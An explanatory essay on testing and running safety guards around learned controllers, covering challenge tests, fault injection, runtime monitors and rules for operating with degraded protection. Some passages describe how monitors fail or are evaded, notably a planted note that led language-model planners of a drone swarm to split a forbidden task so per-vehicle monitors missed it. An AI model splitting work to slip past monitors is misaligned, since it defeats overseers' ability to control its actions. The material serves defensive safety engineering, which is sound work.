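A challenge is safest in a simulator. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes a simple way to produce dangerous commands there. The researchers record a learned driver's actions on a clear road, then replay them on a road with obstacles, as if the driver had not seen them. They test every guard on the same mistakes, so any difference in outcome comes from the guards. Tsai and Hariri placed their faulty commands near restricted zones, checkpoint decisions and points where time was short, to see whether a monitor would react before recovery became impossible.

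A simulator may not reproduce the real computer's delays or settings. To test with the real ones, a tester can disconnect the cart's motor, feed the filter a false position and record the commands it sends. This tests the installed software at its real speed but leaves out the position sensor and the brakes. For a complete test, the tester can reconnect everything and move the filter's limit to the middle of the track, where overrunning it is harmless. The tester must move the limit back afterwards.

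With a software agent, the tester can replace the real tool with a dummy that only records each call. If the gate lets a forbidden payment through, the call appears in the record and no money moves.

### How many challenges are enough?

Suppose a hole covers one input in 10,000, and a tester picks inputs at random. The chance of missing the hole n times in a row is 0.9999^n. For a 95 per cent chance of finding it, this has to fall to 0.05, so

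n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999) ≈ 30,000.

A computer that runs 100 tests a second can finish 30,000 tests in five minutes. On a real cart, at half a minute per test, they would take 250 hours.

Targeted challenges find a missing limit in far fewer tests than random testing does, but they can overlook a small gap. The table compares one challenge ten centimetres from each wall with random tests, in which every position on the track and every speed up to 1 metre per second in either direction is equally likely.

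| Fault | Share of random tests that reveal it | Random tests for a 95% chance | One challenge at each wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-hand limit missing | 1 in 16 | 47 | Finds it |
| No limit in the last centimetre before the left wall | 1 in 404 | About 1,200 | Misses it |
| Hole covering 1 input in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | Finds it only by luck |

A third targeted challenge, right beside the wall, would immediately reveal the gap in the second row. It makes sense to concentrate tests at the edge of the safe set, where a gap can let the system out.

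A tester could also command full speed towards the nearer wall at every centimetre of the last half metre at each end of the track. These 100 tests would find every gap at least a centimetre wide in the part of the track where a limit can matter. This is practical because only the cart's position has to vary. If a machine's state has four quantities and each needs 200 steps, a full grid has 1.6 billion points. Random testing would need even more tests, about 4.8 billion for a 95 per cent chance of finding a hole that fills one cell of that grid.

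Small shields are easier to check. If a shield is a table of 10,000 entries, a program can check every entry and will certainly find a single wrong one, while 30,000 random tests would take three times the work and could still miss it. But the program needs an independent source for the right answers. If it uses the same model of the environment that produced the table, it will miss any errors that came from the model. Tables also grow quickly, and ten more yes-or-no facts about the situation turn 10,000 entries into about 10 million.

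If random tests of a safety layer find no faults, any remaining faults probably affect only a limited share of the possible cases. The risk of an accident could still be high, because it depends on how often the controller reaches those cases, as with the shield that had one wrong entry.

### How engineers scan an air filter

Cleanrooms, where manufacturers make sterile drugs and computer chips, depend on air filters that can also develop small, invisible leaks. ISO's *Cleanrooms and associated controlled environments* (2019) describes the international test methods, and Whyte's *Filter leak testing with an LSAPC* (2022) explains the one that uses a particle counter.

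The tester releases particles into the air upstream of the filter and scans the clean side, including the frame and seal, by moving a probe in overlapping passes about 3 centimetres from the surface. If the count is too high anywhere, the tester holds the probe over that spot, normally for ten seconds, to confirm the leak. For most high-efficiency filters, a leak is any place that lets through more than 0.01 per cent of the test particles. The limit is 0.1 per cent for a class with an overall efficiency of at least 99.95 but below 99.995 per cent. For less efficient filters, the customer and supplier agree on a limit.

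Measuring the filter as a whole would be a poor substitute for scanning it with a probe, because a small leak barely changes the total. Suppose a filter 60 centimetres square lets through 1 per cent of the particles over an area of 8 square centimetres, the size of a standard probe opening. That is 100 times the usual limit, but it raises the share of particles that get through the whole filter by only about 0.002 percentage points.

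The scan also has to be slow enough. Whyte calculates that the standard rectangular probe, moving at 5 centimetres per second, needs about 424 million particles per cubic metre to count an average of four particles as it passes a leak right at the limit. Counts roughly follow a Poisson distribution, so the probe would register nothing about 2 per cent of the time. At twice the speed, the average falls to two and the tester would miss the leak about 14 per cent of the time.

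*HEPA Air Filtration in Cleanrooms* (2022), a bulletin from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), requires a leak test at the factory and another after installation, because handling can damage a filter in between. NIH repeats the test at least once a year, or every six months in its cleanest spaces, and scans any repaired area again.

A guard around a controller needs the same attention to each place and each change, but is much harder to cover completely. The 60-centimetre filter has only two dimensions, and a probe 8 centimetres wide can cross all of it in under two minutes, not counting overlaps. The filter's acceptance limit does not carry over either, because a tiny leak adds only a few particles to a room, while a small hole in a permission gate can let through a whole payment.

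### Breaking things on purpose

Fault injection means introducing a fault deliberately to test how a system responds. An engineer can send bad commands to a guard, and can also damage a copy of the guard and check whether any test fails. If the engineer deletes the copy's left-hand limit and every test still passes, the tests are inadequate.

The personal-assistant project required people to test each new check before relying on it, by introducing the violation it was meant to catch, seeing the check fail, and then undoing the change. Wu reports that this exposed several kinds of useless check besides the 67 empty ones, including some that searched the code for a phrase and found it in their own text.

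Seeded faults also give a rough estimate of how much a test misses. If a test finds 18 of 20, its estimated coverage is 90 per cent, the figure assumed earlier for the yearly proof test. With so few faults, the true coverage could plausibly be from 68 to 99 per cent. The estimate also depends on how closely the seeded faults resemble real ones. *Towards Safety-Aware Mutation Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) proposes using a safety analysis to choose which faults to seed, with standard types such as shifted positions, delays and wrong classifications.

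Some seeded faults have no visible effect because another part makes up for them. The same paper's example is a car that relies more on its laser scanner than on its cameras, which would hide faults in the camera data. The engineer then has to work out whether the test was too weak or the fault was harmless. A camera fault that is harmless while the scanner works may matter if the scanner fails.

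An injected fault may also fail to take effect. In *EAST*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) test learned robot controllers in detailed simulations with faults such as swapped instructions, delayed commands and an arm that lets go too early. For each run, their software checks whether the fault occurred before scoring the result. They tried all 74 applicable combinations of task, controller and fault type, and obtained valid evidence for 63. Counting the other 11 as passes would have made the controllers look safer than the evidence showed. In 82 valid runs, the robot finished its task but broke a safety rule, so a test that checked only task completion would have missed the violation.

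People can only seed faults they have thought of. Wu reviewed 15 incidents and found that the checks in place at the time could not have fully caught any of them. The checks added afterwards would have at least half-blocked the same kind of failure in 13. People found about 70 per cent of the silent failures by reading the program's output and noticing something odd. These figures come from one system and leave out every fault that the tests caught early, so they understate the value of testing. They still support having someone regularly look at what a guarded machine does.

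### Is the verified guard the one that is running?

A proof or a test applies to a particular version of the guard. Engineers can check whether the installed file matches the verified one by comparing their hashes, short fingerprints that almost certainly change if any part of a file does. This takes a fraction of a second and would detect the cart's deleted limit if the limit was part of the file.

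The comparison also has to include settings and data. One component of the personal assistant looked for a file in three places, but the installation process had put it in a fourth, so the component switched to an unfiltered mode for five days. It logged the switch, but nobody read the entry. Its tests passed because they put the files where the component expected them.

Sometimes the installed guard is a translation of the verified one, for example when a tool turns a written rule into a program. The two are supposed to differ, so a simple file comparison doesn't work. Zheng and colleagues point to translation validation, in which an independent checker compares each translated result with its source. Nobody then has to prove that the translator is always right, which is particularly useful if the translator is a language model.

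An installed copy can match the verified version exactly and still not be running. Someone had written, tested and installed a daily job for the personal assistant but never added it to the schedule. The assistant's developers now compare the list of jobs that should run with the list of jobs that do. Comparing a guard with its verified version also can't reveal mistakes in the verified version itself, such as a barrier function that ignores braking distance.

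### Checks during operation

Between challenge tests, a machine can check its guard's assumptions against how it actually moves. For example, with the load that doubles the cart's mass, a gentle brake that should slow the cart by 0.2 metres per second every second slows it by only 0.1, so the software can raise an alarm long before the first hard stop. Accurate predictions are weaker evidence that the guard is sound, because they cover only the conditions the machine has met so far. They also cannot reveal that a limit has been deleted, because the model of the cart would still be right.

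*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) describes a check for guards with learned barrier functions. The check works without a model of the machine's motion. It needs only the observed path and one evaluation of the barrier per step, which took 0.42 milliseconds in a robot task. An alarm means the barrier may no longer apply. In one test system, the alarms went off even though the system never left the safe set, and retraining the barrier removed them. A machine that stops at every alarm will therefore sometimes abandon a task it would have finished safely.

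The guard's solver should also be checked while it runs. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) points out that a failed or late solution can undermine the safety guarantee. In every cycle without a valid solution, the software should raise an alarm as well as switch to the fallback. Gao and colleagues add that a filter needs fresh estimates of the machine's state, so the check should include the age of each reading.

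Checks for hidden faults work best with data that the controller does not use. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that a safety filter that uses the same corrupted camera stream or map as the planner can repeat the planner's mistake. For example, a separate distance sensor near a wall could reveal a delayed position reading that both the filter and the controller accept.

The rate of overrides can show that something has changed, though it doesn't measure safety. If a guard normally overrides its controller twice an hour, at random times, a gap of 90 minutes would occur by chance only about 5 per cent of the time. A challenge test can then show whether the guard has failed or the controller has improved. If overrides normally happen once a month, it takes three months without an override to get the same evidence, so this check is of little use for guards that seldom act.

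Zhou and colleagues warn that raising a monitor's alarm threshold just to reduce interventions "can conceal declining safety." Suppose a monitor scores danger from 0 to 1 and raises an alarm above 0.7. After the controller is retrained, alarms rise from two a day to ten. Raising the threshold to 0.9 might bring them back to two, whether the scores rose because the monitor overestimates the danger of the new behaviour or because the robot now passes closer to people. Engineers need new evidence from the updated robot to distinguish these causes, including cases where they know whether there was real danger.

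### Lost messages and false all-clears

A monitor may also miss a violation because the evidence never reaches it. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric*, Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues (2026) simulated a surveillance mission in which language models planned the actions of three drones and a ground vehicle. The rules forbade the group from assembling a complete profile of a protected site, but a note planted by an attacker led the planners to divide the work. Each vehicle collected one of the four parts while staying within its own limits.

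As a group, the vehicles broke three rules: they collected the full profile, exceeded their total allowance for radio transmissions, and entered a restricted zone without permission. Monitors on the individual vehicles detected none of these violations. A central monitor that used whatever messages arrived detected all three when communications worked.

The researchers then removed one message, about the images of the site. The central monitor received only three parts of the profile and wrongly reported no violation. When they jammed one drone instead, the monitor lost another part of the profile and some of the radio transmissions, so two rules wrongly appeared to be satisfied.

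A second monitor design gave no false all-clears. It numbers the messages, so a missing one leaves a gap, and it uses a clock away from the vehicles to detect when a vehicle has gone silent. It confirmed no more violations than the first monitor, but it reported "unknown" for the three it could not confirm. When Kekatos and colleagues switched off the check for gaps, the false all-clear from the lost message came back, and without the clock, so did the two from jamming.

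The clock has to wait before it treats a silent vehicle as missing. With a limit of 2 seconds, ordinary delays caused about 2.9 false reports of silence per mission. A limit of 5 seconds reduced this to about 0.5. A limit of 10 seconds eliminated the false reports, but the monitor then took about 9 seconds to detect jamming.

Kekatos and colleagues describe these as controlled experiments, which show whether each part of the design works, not how often it would succeed in the field. The main experiments also assume that vehicles report their actions truthfully. Still, the principle applies well beyond drones. Zheng and colleagues recommend that any component report an "unknown" or degraded status when its data are missing or too uncertain. For the cart, a position reading that is too old should count as unknown, and the filter should then stop the cart. A fail-open gate would let the action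 through despite an unknown result, so reporting that status would give no protection.

### Two states that look the same

A monitor that always reported "unknown" would never give a false all-clear, but it would be useless. Wan and colleagues proved how far a guard can avoid both false all-clears and useless reports when it cannot fully observe the machine.

Take an action that is safe in one state and unsafe in another. Let b be the chance that the guard refuses the action in the safe state, and r the chance that it permits something unsafe in the dangerous state. Let s measure how well the guard's observations separate the two states, from 0 if they look identical to 1 if it can always tell them apart. (Formally, s is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the two states in the probability of any event the guard could observe.) Then

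r + b + s ≥ 1.

In the safe state, the guard permits the action with probability 1 − b. Its observations differ by at most s between the safe and dangerous states, so it permits the action in the dangerous state with probability at least 1 − b − s. Each such permission is an error, so r is at least 1 − b − s.

Suppose the cart is half a metre from the wall and the controller requests a speed of 1 metre per second. An empty cart can just stop in time, but a loaded cart with twice the mass cannot. If the guard has no information about the load, s is 0, and a guard that permits this speed 95 per cent of the time for the empty cart must also permit it 95 per cent of the time for the loaded one. To reduce the loaded cart's rate to 1 per cent while keeping the empty cart's at 95, the guard would need observations with s of at least 0.94.

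More measurements may help. For one common type of noisy sensor, Wan and colleagues show that s grows no faster than the square root of the number of measurements. If the difference between the two states is a tenth of the sensor's typical error, s cannot reach 0.94 with fewer than about 350 measurements. If the sensor does not respond to the difference at all, taking more measurements will not help.

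The theorem still allows safe operation. Engineers can make the dangerous state impossible, for instance with a platform that cannot hold a heavy load. The guard can also permit only actions that are safe in both states, which for the cart means a speed of at most 0.71 metres per second at half a metre from the wall. If no useful action is safe in both states, the guard can hand over control to a fallback that engineers have verified for both.

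The same reasoning applies to the cart, whose intact and damaged filters produced identical logs. An alarm based on those logs that caught the missing limit 95 per cent of the time would also go off 95 per cent of the time for an intact filter. A single challenge test near the left wall distinguishes the two filters.

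## Should a guard layer with one known fault stay in service?

IEC's *Corrigendum 1* (2016), a correction to the process-industry safety standard IEC 61511, says that a detected failure can still end in an accident if the guard is needed before operators bring the process to a safe state. Someone has to decide what the machine may do until the repair. An instruction to "treat the guard as failed" doesn't settle that, because it can mean giving the guard no credit in the safety argument, restricting what the machine may do, or stopping the machine.

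### No credit, but still switched on

Engineers can stop counting a damaged guard in the safety calculation without removing it from the machine. Suppose a machine faces one demand every ten years and has two independent guards, each with the earlier average probability of 0.0044 of being broken. The calculated accident rate is about one in 390,000 years. When a test finds a hole in one guard, the engineers assume that it will miss every demand and count only the other, which gives one accident in about 2,300 years. If that rate is acceptable, the machine can keep running with the damaged guard in place, since whatever the guard still blocks is extra protection beyond what the engineers counted.

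That extra protection can be large. In the battery study, Cao and colleagues gave a filter clearances to the terminals that were typically wrong by 20 millimetres, twice the filter's safety margin. The robot arm brought its load within 20 millimetres of both terminals in 9.4 per cent of runs, compared with 1.6 per cent when the clearances were exact and 26.9 per cent with no filter. On a strict view this filter had failed, but switching it off would have nearly tripled the rate of these close approaches.

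Some guards are better switched off. In the same study, a monitor that reacted only to physical contact interfered with 9.7 per cent of the arm's actions and did not reduce the hazard. With the monitor on, the arm lost 17 successful runs and gained two. A damaged guard can also cause harm, as Auto GCAS might with bad navigation data, and people may keep trusting a guard they can see running, as people did with lamps in mines.

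A safety layer can get partial credit for reducing risk. *The long awaited IEC 61511 edition 2 and what it means* (Derbyshire, 2016) describes how the standard treats a plant's ordinary control system, which may not meet the requirements for safety equipment. Engineers may still claim that it cuts a risk by a factor of up to ten. The rule was not written for damaged guards, but a damaged guard could reasonably get a similar capped credit if tests had shown what it still catches.

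### The case for stopping at the first fault

A test that finds a gap rarely shows how big it is. If the cart's filter passes a command of 1 metre per second when the cart is ten centimetres from the left wall, the gap could be a centimetre long, or the whole left-hand limit could be missing. Until someone has mapped the gap, any figure for the remaining protection is a guess, and the person making it may badly want the machine back in service.

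One fault also makes others more likely. If two guards share a tenth of their faults, finding a fault in one raises the chance that the other is broken from 0.44 per cent to about 10 per cent. The time between accidents then falls from 2,300 years to about 100, until someone tests the other guard and finds it sound.

A simple rule is also harder to argue with. A guard that works only half the time has a 97 per cent chance of passing at least one of five tests, so a crew that repeats a failed test until the guard passes learns almost nothing. NRC's *Operability Determinations* (2019), a manual chapter for inspectors at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, does not accept such a pass as proof unless someone has found the cause of the earlier failure or corrected it. At Buncefield, a rule that stopped deliveries when the gauge first stuck would have forced somebody to deal with the gauge about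 three months before the explosion.

The strict rule gives people a reason not to look for faults or not to report them, because every reported fault stops the work. It would also mean shutting down filters that lose protection only gradually, even when their errors are too small to matter.

### Degraded but operable

US nuclear plants can keep running with some defects. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission calls equipment operable if it can perform its specified safety function, and presumes that it can until a defect has more than a trivial effect on that function. The plant then needs further evidence to keep calling the equipment operable, and a senior operator on shift decides. The evidence has to give "reasonable assurance", not certainty, so a pump that has become somewhat more likely to fail can still count as operable.

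The manual's example is an emergency diesel generator with a bearing that runs hot during a test. The senior operator may decide that the presumption still holds. An inspector who disagrees should bring technical evidence, such as a rising temperature trend or a lower limit in the manufacturer's manual.

The NRC recognises no state between operable and inoperable, no matter how finely people weigh the evidence. The operator has to ignore how rare an emergency is, assume that it happens, and judge whether the equipment would work. By that standard, the cart's filter without its left-hand limit is inoperable even if the controller never drives left.

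Even then the reactor may keep running. According to NRC's *Operability Guidance*, a plant that falls below its minimum equipment must either shut down or take the remedial actions that its technical specifications permit. The specifications typically let a plant with two redundant sets of safety equipment run on one for a limited time. NRC can also choose not to enforce a requirement if the resulting shutdown would have no safety benefit or could further weaken the electricity grid during a storm.

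### Flying with a listed fault

Airlines work from a list approved before the fault occurred. *Inoperative instruments and equipment*, a US regulation on eCFR, generally forbids take-off with broken equipment unless an approved minimum equipment list allows it. The list cannot include required equipment that is essential for safe operation in all conditions.

The Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for operators, *Development and Use of an Operator's MEL, NEF Program, and CDL* (2023), explains the reasoning. An aircraft that will not fly in icing conditions, for example, does not need working de-icing equipment. An entry in the minimum equipment list (MEL) can restrict the flight, for instance to visual flight rules, and sets a deadline for the repair. The standard deadlines are 3, 10 and 120 days, not counting the day of discovery.

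The FAA counts an item as inoperative if it does not work consistently within its approved limits. A half-working item is therefore inoperative, but the aircraft may still fly. Aviation classes each part as either working or not, but allows for degrees when judging the whole aircraft. The saying about the broken wire treats these two judgments as one.

To put an item on the European master list, a manufacturer has to consider the worst failure that could follow the known fault. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) requires that the two together should not be hazardous or catastrophic, and allows exceptions only with a numerical safety analysis. The manufacturer also has to consider the outside event that the broken item was there to protect against.

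For commercial flights, EASA's guidance gives an airline ten days to repair a faulty autopilot if another one works, but only three if none does. In either case, maintenance staff normally have to deactivate the faulty autopilot so that it cannot engage during the flight.

Short deadlines matter because the danger from a second failure grows faster than the time spent waiting. Suppose one of two guards is broken, the other has just passed a test, and silent faults arrive at a rate λ of one per million hours. Over T hours, the expected time with no protection at all is

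λT²/2.

That is about 9 seconds for a three-day wait and about 4 hours for a 120-day wait, so waiting 40 times as long gives 1,600 times the exposure.

EASA reserves the 120-day deadline for items that the crew does not routinely rely on and that the crew's training and habits do not depend on. The same test would make sense for learned controllers, since a long deadline would be hard to justify for a controller that was trained with the protection of the limit that has now failed.

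EASA's model text states that a list is unlikely to cover every combination of simultaneous faults, and leaves the operator to work out how the faults interact.

### Measures for a limited time

Process plants sometimes have to bypass a safety function to test or repair it while the plant runs. Derbyshire reports that the second edition of IEC 61511 requires a maximum time for the bypass and compensating measures that keep the plant safe meanwhile. Instrumentation Tools, a trade website, quotes the definition of these measures as planned and documented methods for managing risk while the performance of the safety system is known to be degraded.

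A hazard analysis must first show that these measures reduce the risk enough. Every bypass must be authorised and logged, and it should leave the alarms and the manual shutdown working. If the plant cannot meet these conditions, it can shut down, which Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast* gives as the other option when a fault is found.

A compensating measure has to do what the guard no longer does, and do it in time. If a software agent's payment gate is broken, a person can approve each payment, because a payment can wait. A person watching the cart could not replace its left-hand limit, and a rubber buffer would be more useful. An intact filter would start to slow the cart half a metre from the wall, and at 1 metre per second a person would have half a second to act.

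### A decision with numbers

Suppose a machine faces 0.01 demands per hour, each missed demand costs 1,000, and stopping the machine costs 5 per hour. If its damaged guard still catches 99 per cent of demands, running on costs

0.01 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 0.1 per hour,

so stopping would cost 50 times as much. If the controller meets the hole on every demand, the cost is

0.01 × 1 × 1,000 = 10 per hour,

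and stopping is better. The break-even point is a guard that misses half of all demands.

The 99 per cent has to describe the demands that this controller makes, not all possible inputs.

The size of the loss from a missed demand matters as much as the share of demands the guard misses. If each missed demand loses 100,000, running with the guard that catches 99 per cent loses 10 per hour on average, which is more than stopping would lose. The guard would have to catch at least 99.5 per cent to justify keeping it in service.

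Suppose the machine is now restricted to running slowly, which loses work worth 1 per hour and cuts the number of demands to a tenth.

| Response | Cost per hour if the guard catches 99% | Cost per hour if the controller always meets the hole |
|---|---|---|
| Run as before | 0.1 | 10 |
| Run slowly | 1.01 | 2 |
| Stop | 5 | 5 |

Running slowly is never much worse than the best option here, so it is attractive while nobody knows how bad the hole is. It has the lowest expected loss if the chance that the controller always meets the hole is above about 10 per cent; below that, running as before is better. With these figures, stopping is never the best of the three.

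All the figures are invented, and a different restriction could easily change the ranking of the options. If slow running cost 4 per hour and only halved the demands, its worst-case cost would be 9, and stopping would again be the better choice. Where someone could die, the operator may first have to keep the risk below a fixed limit, whatever stopping costs.

### When stopping is the danger

The stopping cost of 5 applies only if the machine can stop safely, which an aircraft in flight cannot. Minimum equipment lists therefore put the decision before departure. The FAA treats take-off as beginning when the pilot starts to apply power, and any item not on the list must work at that point. A list can also allow a flight to a place where mechanics can make the repair. In the air, the crew can land early or avoid conditions that would require the broken equipment.

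A car on a motorway is an intermediate case, because it can stop but may be hit from behind. Suppose its guard has failed completely, the next exit is ten minutes away, and demands and losses are as before. Driving to the exit has an expected cost of

0.01 × (1/6) × 1,000 = 1.7.

If stopping in the lane carries a 1 per cent chance of an equally severe crash, its expected loss is 10, so the car should drive on to the exit. But if the passengers discovered the same fault before an eight-hour journey, they should stay at home, because the expected loss from going would be 80, while the loss from staying would be 40, at 5 per hour.

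The answer for the moving car also depends on the demand rate. If whatever broke the guard also makes the controller steer badly, so that a demand arrives every hour, the loss from driving to the exit is about 167, and even stopping in the lane is better.

A hard shoulder would be safer than either, if the car can still reach it. Slowing down in lane often wasn't enough in the driving benchmark.

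### Retreating or holding still

Holding still may not be the safest response, even for a robot arm on a bench. Cao and colleagues compared four fallbacks for actions that their filter rejected. The arm could hold still, retreat from the terminals, make the smallest correction that satisfied the filter, or take the first acceptable action from a list that began with those closest to the original command. The terminals stood at carrying height between the arm's pick-up and drop-off points. The table gives ranges because the researchers tested each fallback with three versions of the filter's rule.

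| Fallback | Completed the task | Came within 20 mm of both terminals |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 45% | 27% |
| Hold still | 14–15% | 4–5% |
| Retreat | 43–44% | 2% |
| Smallest correction | 44–47% | 11–16% |
| First acceptable action from the list | 39–52% | 16–36% |

Task success was about 30 percentage points lower when the arm held still than when it retreated, and safety was no better. The filter intervened on about 21 per cent of the arm's actions when the arm held still, but on only 2 per cent when it retreated. The arm probably stayed beside the terminals while the controller kept issuing the same forbidden command.

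The small corrections kept the load moving along the edge of the forbidden region, where the next step could easily take it too close. One version of the list method did worse than no filter. These results are evidence against the usual design of a safety filter, which makes the smallest correction it can.

With the study's second controller, the hazard stayed at 9.4 per cent when the robot held still, the same as without the filter, and fell to between 3 and 6 per cent when it retreated. These results all come from simulations, without a live battery. Holding still also meant refusing one movement at a time, so the results are little evidence about switching a robot off for repair. Retreating requires free space, so an arm with people on every side might do better to hold still.

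### What should change the decision

Whether a faulty guard layer can stay in service depends mainly on whether someone has mapped the fault. If tests show that the light cart's filter fails only between 30 and 31 centimetres along the track, engineers can write a new proof that the limit beyond the gap keeps the cart off the wall. They can then rely on the filter again without repairing it. An intermittent or unexplained fault is a reason to stop, as is a fault from an update that also changed other limits nobody has tested yet.

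A restriction helps only if something reliable enforces it. For the cart without its left-hand limit, a bolted-down barrier would keep it on the right half of the track, but an instruction that only the controller has to obey would be worthless. If an agent's payment gate is broken, the operator can withdraw the agent's access to the payment system and let it continue other work. If nothing outside the damaged guard can enforce the restriction, the operator can only run the system as before or stop it.

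Evidence that the controller stays away from the hole can justify a milder response, but the operator should not retrain the controller or give it new tasks until the hole is repaired. If the controller trained behind the limit that has failed, the operator also needs to test it in a simulator without that limit before trusting it to stay away. If outsiders can influence the controller, for instance through messages a software agent reads, it is safer to assume that the controller will reach the hole every time.

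Restricted running is possible only if the fallback works from every state the restricted machine can reach and does not share the guard's fault. If a late position sensor feeds both the filter and the emergency stop, the automatic stop may come too late to prevent a crash, even when the machine is running slowly. In that case, a person should stop the machine by hand while it is somewhere safe to stop.
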